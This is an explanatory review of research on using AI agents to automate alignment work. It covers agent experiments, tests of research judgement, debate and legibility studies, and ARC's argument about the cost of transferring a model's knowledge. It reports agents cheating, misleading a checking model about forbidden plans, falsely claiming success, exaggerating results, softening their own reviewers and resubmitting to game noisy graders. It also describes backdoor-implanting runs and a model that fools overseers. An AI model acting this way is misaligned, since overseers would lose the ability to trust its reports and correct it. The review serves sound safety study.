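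According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. To check whether the improvement was specific to the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also ran Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models behaved better on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, although these were far smaller than a frontier model. Variety in the benchmarks mattered, because agents that pursued a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised. The agents' results in this study held up outside the original test much better than they had in April's production trial.

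For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one failure. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the people never saw how their ideas scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. However, the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Rather than treating this as a direct contest, Chen and colleagues saw it as support for having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

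Another experiment tested whether agents benefit from human guidance. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own, so a person's choice of starting point added little. This does not show that human ideas are useless, because the agents had already read the relevant literature in both cases.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded them. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts.

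### A weaker model working on a stronger one

In all of these experiments, a strong model worked on weaker ones. The generation-by-generation plan requires weaker models to work on stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and the early version scores 158. The early version had received some initial training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once.

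It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained around 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on the Petri audits to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

This is a striking result for so little data, but the comparison is narrow. Sonnet 5 had been trying to satisfy the same audit that measured the outcome, and that audit covered only ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, and Sonnet 5 had to change behaviour that an auditor could already recognise as bad, rather than discover something people did not know. Chen and colleagues named eliciting latent knowledge as a hard-to-supervise task, unlike the ones they had studied.

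### What the prices include

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 covers the use of Claude but not the GPUs on which the agents trained the small models. The April figure of $22 includes GPUs, so the two figures do not show that agents became five times cheaper between April and August.

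Both figures are the price of running an agent and exclude the compute Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. ARC's argument is about that training compute, which counts towards a safety method's overhead. A developer can reuse an assistant once it exists, but the hourly price does not show whether the developer could afford to train one good enough for the job.

The overhead also depends on the size of the assistants. Anthropic does not publish how large its models are, but a frontier model such as Opus is far larger than a student with four billion parameters. If a developer had trained Opus only to improve that student, the overhead would have been enormous. The largest models in the August study, which agents worked on for a week, had 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents probably also had more knowledge than these models about almost every question they faced. An assistant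 that helps to oversee a frontier model would lack that advantage. Among the Anthropic experiments, only the trial of Sonnet 5 came close to this.

### Research without a score

An agent whose work is scored finds out quickly whether an idea has worked. It can fail a hundred times and still succeed, because only its best score is kept. Without a score, the agent has to decide for itself what would count as an answer, whether an experiment was a fair test and when to give up on an approach, and nothing corrects it if it judges any of these badly.

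Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much difference the score makes. They wanted to know how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, apart from how well they program. The model under test therefore only described experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. There were eight tasks in AI research and development, among them selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then calculated

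compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

where both figures are the hours needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. (These are running costs as well.) The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

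Jaffe and Sherburn then withheld the score on four of the tasks. The models knew that a hidden test existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had access to the score, so it is unclear how much worse they would have done without it. Both models tried to compensate by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it guessed would resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

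Hiding the score seems to make agents less efficient, but it did not stop them from making progress. The tasks still had a definite goal, and the models could guess roughly what would score well on the test. Good solutions also did not require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every component already existed in the literature. The human experts invented nothing either. Most of their submissions and most of the stronger model submissions combined known techniques.

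*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which agents had a score to improve but needed a better idea to improve it. A recent paper had introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method. After adjusting for the extra time its technique took, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain, apparently by reusing earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models exaggerated their results in their reports, and the researchers had to check every claim.

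The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the technique and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but abandoned the attempt after several discouraging experiments. The models had trouble making the technique work even when they had the right idea.

This result complicates the division between tasks with a score and tasks without one. The agents in the Anthropic studies had a score, but they could also run cheap experiments and had plenty of published techniques to adapt. They could reach a good solution through many small improvements. If a solution requires a technique far from anything the agents have tried, they may learn from the score only that they have not found it yet.

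In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They found two groups of researchers with finished but unpublished papers, and gave each paper's central question to an agent. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect that data has changed in ways that make a certain type of model unreliable. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus GPU credits. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

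They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were similar to those the researchers had started with. But they abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests, often on data they had made up or picked by hand. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

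The agents also had AI reviewers, one of which used a conference's review form and did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. Its criticisms overlapped heavily with those the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but did not redesign the study. Unlike a benchmark score, a review may list a fatal flaw alongside a dozen small ones, and the agents treated all the flaws as roughly equal.

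Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in the August study, so a difference in the model's ability cannot explain the difference in results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to run the agent failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The test was also harder than a benchmark in other ways, because the agents had to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

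Models have improved since these experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But the newest models still fall short in ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

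A developer could try to train agents to be better at research that has no score, but the training would need some way to tell good research from bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to get one from human judgement. They asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements in pairs and rate the proposals again. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons between proposals, where chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 comparisons on which the raters were confident and the difference in ratings was large. They estimated that another researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were hard to distinguish from chance.

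Agents might instead learn good judgement on scored tasks and then apply it to unscored ones. One of *TASTE*'s developers was unsure how well this would work. The generation-by-generation plan needs either something like this transfer or people who can judge the agents' conceptual research themselves.

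## Whether people can understand and check what the assistants produce

An engineer who reads an assistant's report might gain a correct answer, a reason to trust that answer, or an understanding that carries over to new cases. Suppose the assistant reports that a certain voltage corrupts the memory chip in the SmartVault's camera. If this is true, an engineer who believes the report has the correct answer, and one who repeats the bench test also has a reason to trust it. But neither can tell whether a different chip has the same weakness, because neither knows why the voltage corrupts this one.

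The vault's operator needs to know why, to devise new training examples. The research people learn from also has to be correct. An engineer who studies a plausible but false explanation understands the world less well than before, and may then confidently write wrong labels.

### Errors that get past reviewers

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain how people could come to trust false research even if no agent deliberately sabotages it. Alignment research includes many hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. One is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one. Another is combining many results into a single estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning that it pursues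 a hidden goal.

Human judgement on such questions has often been poor. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Experiments eventually corrected them, as usually happens in fields where ideas are easy to test. Alignment researchers cannot give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests. If they misjudge these substitutes, they may find out only after someone has released a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) contrasts this with tasks where researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust. A shortage of such tasks could make alignment research slower to automate than research that makes AI more capable.

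Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot, mainly because of training. Training makes the kinds of error that reviewers notice rarer, but when reviewers miss an error, the agent earns the same reward as it would for correct work. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a batch of papers and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the others, 20 errors remain and reviewers would catch only half. The research is much better, but a reader who finds an error in it now has more reason to suspect that there are others.

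Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later agents may base their arguments on unfamiliar concepts, or on rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. People could not follow those arguments, let alone find the mistakes in them.

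In developers' own tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but they have more trouble with work that is hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that such work often seems to be going well but turns out to be much less useful than it looked. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helps in simple cases, but agents that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to milder reviews.

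### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people may draw the wrong conclusion from them together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, the theory that a language model behaves like one of the characters it learned about from human writing. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

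Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers start out believing that the agent is scheming with probability 0.2. Each paper reports one test, which an agent that is not scheming always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test with probability 0.5. If the theory is wrong, the tests look for the wrong thing and a scheming agent always passes. The researchers think the theory is right with probability 0.9. A scheming agent therefore passes any single test with probability

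0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

The agent passes all ten. A researcher who treats the tests as independent calculates that a scheming agent would do this with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the agent is scheming:

(0.2 × 0.0025) / (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.0006

This is about 1 in 1,600. But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten, so a scheming agent would really pass them all with probability

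0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

With this figure in Bayes' rule, the probability of scheming is about 0.025. The first estimate was too low by a factor of almost forty, even though 0.55 was correct for each test alone.

More papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. After a hundred of them, the first calculation would give a probability of practically zero, but the true figure would still be about 2.4%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, which none of the papers tests. One more test that did not depend on the theory would cut the risk to about 1.2%, even if a scheming agent would pass it half the time.

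In this example the researchers know about the shared assumption and how likely it is to be wrong, but in practice they may know neither. Agents with the same training may share blind spots, and so may the people who review their work. A dependence can also appear suddenly, for instance if many earlier papers assumed that agents could not interfere with their own training and a new agent learns to do so. Researchers could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers to leave fewer dependences to track, but they would have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers have proposed mapping such dependences as a network, but this helps only with those that someone has noticed.

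A commenter on the online summary of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* compared the problem to the pricing of complex credit investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlation between defaults using data from years when house prices had only risen. Their models worked well until prices fell, then all failed at once. The commenter doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody doing the work had an incentive to question the assumption behind it.

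### Whether checking is easier than it looks

Jan Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2025), he argues that the first automated alignment researcher would work at a human level in a field people already know, so people should be able to read and understand its work. Leike admits his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without a clear measure of success. But he thinks much of alignment research is measurable, and that agents can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many things and repeating the most interesting experiments.

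Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment without AI must also think they would recognise a solution when they had one. He notes, however, that people judge research partly by its source. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and can rely on this when the work is hard to assess. They have weaker evidence of an AI agent's honesty, so its work has to withstand closer inspection. He is optimistic about experimental research partly because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual arguments are harder to evaluate, because people can often check them only by thinking about them.

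Chen and colleagues avoided part of the problem in their August study by using benchmarks to test whether a method worked. Writing a more persuasive paper doesn't raise a method's benchmark score. But someone still has to judge whether a high score means that a model is safe.

The way human scientists check one another's work may also be hard to reproduce. A comment on Leike's essay argues that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research in a field, the critics would tend to make the same mistakes as the researchers. They would also have to check every part of the work, since even a routine programming task involves dozens of small judgements, such as which results to plot.

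Another reader of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* thought that people would trust research done by AI less, because they would know that some of it was bad but not which parts. A million papers by AI agents might change their minds only as much as a few thousand by people. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity, not false confidence.

This is a plausible account of how cautious readers behave, but their safety depends on how they discount the evidence. In the example of the ten papers, suppose a wary reader assumes that a scheming agent would pass each test with probability 0.8 instead of 0.55. The reader then puts the risk at 2.6%, close to the true figure. After a hundred papers, the same reader would put it below one in ten billion, although the true figure would hardly have changed. To avoid this, the reader has to limit the total weight given to the papers, however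 many there are. The lost productivity is also serious for ARC's purpose, because people who do not believe what the assistants discovered have not learned it.

### Experiments with assisted judges

A written critique is one of the simplest ways AI can help people judge difficult material. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had criticisms written by a model than when they worked unaided. But critics can invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, so people have to check the criticisms too.

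*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant helped people review default judgments, which a court may issue when someone does not respond to a lawsuit. The reviewer has to check that the plaintiff's documents meet the legal requirements, with no opposing side to point out mistakes. In a study with a sample of 204, people reviewed these requirements faster and more accurately with the assistant, and they did not become much more likely to reject valid cases. Their improvement over unaided reviewers was also larger than that of the assistant working alone. However, their recall (the share of relevant cases that a reviewer identifies) fell on one of the seven requirements.

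Such a result is unusual. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. People who oversee a system that knows more than they do are in this position.

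Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this problem. In the first, 192 people without specialist knowledge answered difficult questions with two possible answers each. They could talk to GPT-4, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

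In the second experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, but no better at telling which answers were right.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 study in which people talking to a language model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspected that many people had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This works well as long as people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, and the advantage shrinks as models improve.

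Debate has done better in recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject many of them had strong opinions about. They were 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims.

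Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns. Across five experiments, 507 human judges chose a statement before and after the exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance. This comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it defended the false statement half the time. In another experiment, groups of judges read the debate and combined their verdicts by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

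Replacing the human judges with AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

None of these figures measures whether people understood the subject better. One of Carro and colleagues' experiments came closer by asking judges about something the debate had not covered. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debate is about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported early research. Afterwards, the judge is asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who learned from the debate that such aircraft had carried passengers should find this question easier.

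Accuracy on these new questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues described this as a benefit that carries over to related subjects, but the rise was not statistically significant. Even a clear gain would have been weak evidence for what ARC needs, because the judges had to correct one mistaken belief and apply the correction to a closely related question. The vault's operator has to learn a mechanism well enough to invent new uses for it.

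Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can check but non-experts find hard to judge. Non-experts would do the tasks with AI help, and researchers would check their answers against the experts'. Researchers could also give the non-experts a new case without the help, to measure how much of any benefit carried over.

The people in all these studies also judged systems that were not far beyond them in most respects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises an earlier comparison of four games that represent oversight, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

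### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to produce work that is easier to judge, instead of helping the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They called a solution legible if people could easily check it.

A model trained only to get the right answer became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with those the model had written before this training.

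Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for convincing a verifier, a model trained with roughly a thousandth of the computation, with correct solutions when it played a helpful prover and wrong ones when it played a sneaky prover. After each round they trained a new verifier on both types of solution, so that it was harder to fool. By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model to check were also easier for people to check.

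Training the model to be legible made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. A developer competing with others might not want to accept it.

Kim and Lee almost eliminated the tax by using two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to turn its solution into a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while their version of the earlier method was right on 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Both methods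 also used known correct answers to train the verifier.

A legible solution also doesn't necessarily explain how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues wrote that it lets people verify the answer regardless of how the model reached it, which is enough if they only need to know whether the answer is right. But the translator's reasoning may have little to do with the solver's, so people who want to learn how the solver found the answer may be studying an argument that the solver never used.

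### Research that people can still follow

So far, agents' research has been fairly easy to understand. Wen and colleagues reported in April that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. Most of the methods were simple and drew on familiar ideas from statistics and information theory. The researchers called a few "alien", including the method that discards half of the training examples, but they could still explain how it worked.

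Wen and colleagues think that if developers reward agents only for their scores, methods that people find hard to verify will eventually appear. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". To prevent this, they suggested training agents to be legible. There are faint signs of a trend toward more complicated methods. In the April study, the complexity of the agents' methods increased at first and then levelled off, even as scores kept rising. In the August study, methods became more complicated over time for all ten failures.

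The August agents produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required the agents' short papers to explain the reasons for each method and give enough detail to reproduce it. The agent had to finish the paper before it saw any results, which prevented it from inventing a justification afterwards.

The papers give people a starting point for understanding and checking the agents' work, but agents sometimes tried to evade the model that checked them. Of the 39 cheating attempts, eight involved misleading that model about a forbidden plan. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues warned that their agents had not been trying very hard to avoid detection.

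### Runs that are too long to read

The research organisation Arcadia Impact studied how to find out what agents did during a long run. Each run used four to six Claude agents, which competed on a shared leaderboard and typically produced a couple of hundred short reports in about 16 hours. The researchers found it difficult to judge a run's quality from its score or by reading its records. Their best method was to copy an agent's conversation partway through, ask the copy what it was trying to achieve, and have another model rate how well the answer matched the researchers' intentions. They recognised that an agent could lie.

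One task was to teach a model new combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The interviews revealed tricks that the researcher had missed, though they did not spoil the run. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had begun to optimise directly against the hidden test. A third had decided that the test was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

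In another run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then invented harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. This was the most successful of the three runs, but the longer the agents worked, the more they filled their reports with private abbreviations and references to earlier experiments, until the researchers could barely understand the reports. The same problem occurred in the organisation's other runs.

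The third task had no reliable measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and another model graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had noticed that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers asked them to do real research instead, but they kept pursuing the score. The same thing happened in a repeat run with a different model. This time the researcher dismissed the whole run as worthless and was wrong again, because interviews showed that some agents had done real research for a while, including one that collected and analysed posts from an alignment forum.

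These are only three tasks, and in the last one the researchers told the agents which conclusion to argue for, which may have encouraged them to cheat. But the researcher's overall impression was wrong in both directions, even though the runs lasted less than a day. Someone responsible for months of work by thousands of agents could not correct such impressions by reading the records.

To reduce how much people have to read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest a process they call compactification. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers meant to keep as much of its information as possible. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would give the new papers a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

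Suppose the assistants have run 5,000 experiments on different memory chips. A paper listing 50 of the results would help the second agent predict those 50 and perhaps a few others, while one explaining how voltage, temperature and chip design combine to corrupt data might let it predict nearly all 5,000. Explanations that carry over to new cases therefore score higher, and the vault's operator needs such explanations too. People would also have fewer papers to check, and fewer dependences between them to worry about.

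The proposal is only an idea for future research, and its score has two weaknesses. First, the reader is another agent, which may understand shorthand that no person could follow, so developers would also have to test the papers on people. Second, the score measures how well the new papers predict what the old ones concluded, whether or not those conclusions were true. If 5,000 experiments all relied on the same faulty voltmeter, the highest-scoring summary would reproduce its errors.

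## Why the assistants could cost more to train than the model they help oversee

The strategy can fail even with assistants as honest as Christiano and colleagues assumed, if teaching people everything the stronger model knows takes more compute than a competitive method can use. ARC called this counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science". The name is broader than the argument requires, because science could be the more efficient way to learn almost everything, and the strategy would still fail if a small, important part of the model's knowledge took too much compute to learn that way.

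### Unrelated steps, unrelated prices

Gradient descent builds the predictor's picture of the world through billions of small numerical changes that no one has to understand. Assistants can help people improve their own picture much faster, but people still have to understand each change.

Christiano and colleagues saw no direct correspondence between the steps of these two processes, so they had no particular reason to expect both to need the same amount of compute to reach the same knowledge. Either one could need less for any given kind of knowledge.

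An assistant can learn a memory chip's voltage limit by reading the data sheet, which takes almost no computation, while a network that had to infer the limit from footage might need a huge number of examples. But suppose the chip's chance of failing next month depends on thousands of weak patterns in its readings, none of which matters much alone. A network can learn them all together as its loss falls, whereas assistants doing science would have to isolate each one, test it and explain it to an engineer, who would then have to keep thousands of them in mind.

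ARC's own comparison uses AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Christiano and colleagues compared a more powerful future version of AlphaFold with a model that could explain, step by step, what makes a given protein take its shape. They thought it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more to train.

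An explaining model may cost more to train than a predictor partly because of the training data. Laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, so developers can score a predicted shape against the measured one, but they have no comparable collection of correct explanations. An explaining model also has to find true reasons and put them in terms a biologist can use, whereas a predictor can use any calculation that gives the right shape. ARC offered the comparison as an intuition and did not estimate either cost. Cases in which people have learned something from a trained model are better evidence.

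Christiano and colleagues also imagined a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data. People might then know nothing about those networks except that they predict well. Some scientists may accept this. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Schwartz (2022) discusses whether scientists can understand how AI reaches its conclusions and whether they need to.

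A biologist who trusts a predicted shape without an explanation can still test it in a laboratory. The vault's owners can't confirm that the diamond is safe by checking the predictor's forecasts against the footage, because the forecasts can be perfect even when the diamond is gone. If scientists learn to do without explanations, they will have less reason to pay for models that provide them, so oversight budgets will have to cover more of the cost.

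If the budget runs out before people understand everything the predictor has learned, a reporter that bases its answers on the best understanding people have reached will pass every test they can devise. But it will miss any tampering that depends on what they have not yet learned.

### The condition in symbols

ARC made this argument in words, but notation makes the strategy's requirements precise. As before, *C* is the compute used to train the unaligned benchmark. Let *e* be the largest overhead that still counts as competitive, as a fraction of *C*. If *e* is 0.1, developers may use up to a tenth as much compute on safety as they used to train the model.

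For any budget *B*, let *S*(*B*) be everything that people could come to understand if developers spent *B* on training assistants and running their research. Let *K* be everything the model knows that could affect the answer to a question the overseers need to ask. The strategy then requires

*K* ⊆ *S*(*eC*)

which means that everything in *K* must also be in *S*(*eC*). The counterexample is a world in which at least one relevant thing the model knows lies outside *S*(*eC*).

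ARC suggested that the assistants might need much more compute than the model, so that *K* would not fit even inside *S*(*C*). The counterexample works with a weaker claim. If *e* is 0.1, assistants that need 11% as much compute as the model are already over the limit. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the assistants and all of their research.

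The items in *K* are also an unrepresentative sample of all knowledge. The model learned them by gradient descent, so they are likely to include many things that are easy to learn that way. Assisted people may discover a great deal that the model never learned, but none of it helps them meet the condition.

The notation leaves out people's time. If the assistants finish their research within the budget and people then need ten years to study it, the condition is formally met, but the understanding comes too late to be useful.

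### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model took 100 units of compute to train. It used 98 of them to learn knowledge that people can state as fairly simple rules, and 2 to learn patterns like the faint regularities in the chip readings. Suppose also that learning the rules through science takes a twentieth of the compute the model used on them, but learning the patterns that way takes fifty times what the model used.

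| Knowledge | Cost by gradient descent | Relative price of science | Cost by science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules | 98 | 1/20 | 4.9 |
| Patterns | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | | 104.9 |

Passing on everything the model knows would cost 104.9 units, slightly more than training the model itself. With a budget of 10 units, the assistants can teach all of the rules for 4.9 units, and the remaining 5.1 are enough to teach only about 5% of the patterns.

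People now understand about 98.1% of what the model learned, weighted by how much each part cost to learn. A researcher who tested the assistants on topics drawn at random in proportion to that cost would usually find that science cost a twentieth as much as gradient descent. The average would also look reasonable, because science costs only about 5% more overall. But the total cost is more than ten times the budget, and almost all of it comes from the patterns.

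The overhead of full transfer is each kind's share of the training cost, multiplied by the relative price of learning it through science, and added up:

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.049

Making the rules free to learn would reduce this only to 1. The relative price of the patterns would have to fall from 50 to about 2.5 to bring it down to 0.1. So science can be somewhat more expensive than gradient descent for a small part of the knowledge if it is much cheaper for the rest. But the strategy becomes unaffordable if even a small part is very expensive.

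Nobody could itemize costs this way for a real model, because one change to a parameter may improve many forecasts at once, and one scientific theory may explain both the rules and some of the patterns. The example is useful mainly for showing why the strategy shouldn't be judged by an average.

### How much harm a small gap can do

Overseers who understand 98% of what a model knows could still be deceived often, because the vault's AI searches for the plan whose predicted footage people will rate most highly. If it picked plans at random, they would be deceived only rarely.

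A search might cover a million plans, 50 of which exploit a pattern that nobody has learned. These 50 produce flawless footage of the diamond while a thief carries it away. The other plans produce more accurate footage, which sometimes shows a broken window or a struggle. Although the deceptive plans are rare, a thorough search will choose one of them because their footage looks best. The reporter will then report that the diamond is safe.

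The danger therefore depends on how many plans the system considers. A weaker system that considered only 40 would have about a 0.2% chance of coming across one of the deceptive ones, so partial human understanding might be enough to oversee it.

### A possibility without a probability

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues at ARC wrote that their premise at least looks plausible on the surface, but that someone might still refute it. A builder could refute it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. To save the strategy, the builder would also have to show that these groups can learn it within the budget.

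They didn't see how such an argument would go. The builder could keep suggesting ways for people to learn some feature of the world, such as a new experiment or a better microscope. The breaker could answer "no" each time, and the builder would have no contradiction to point to.

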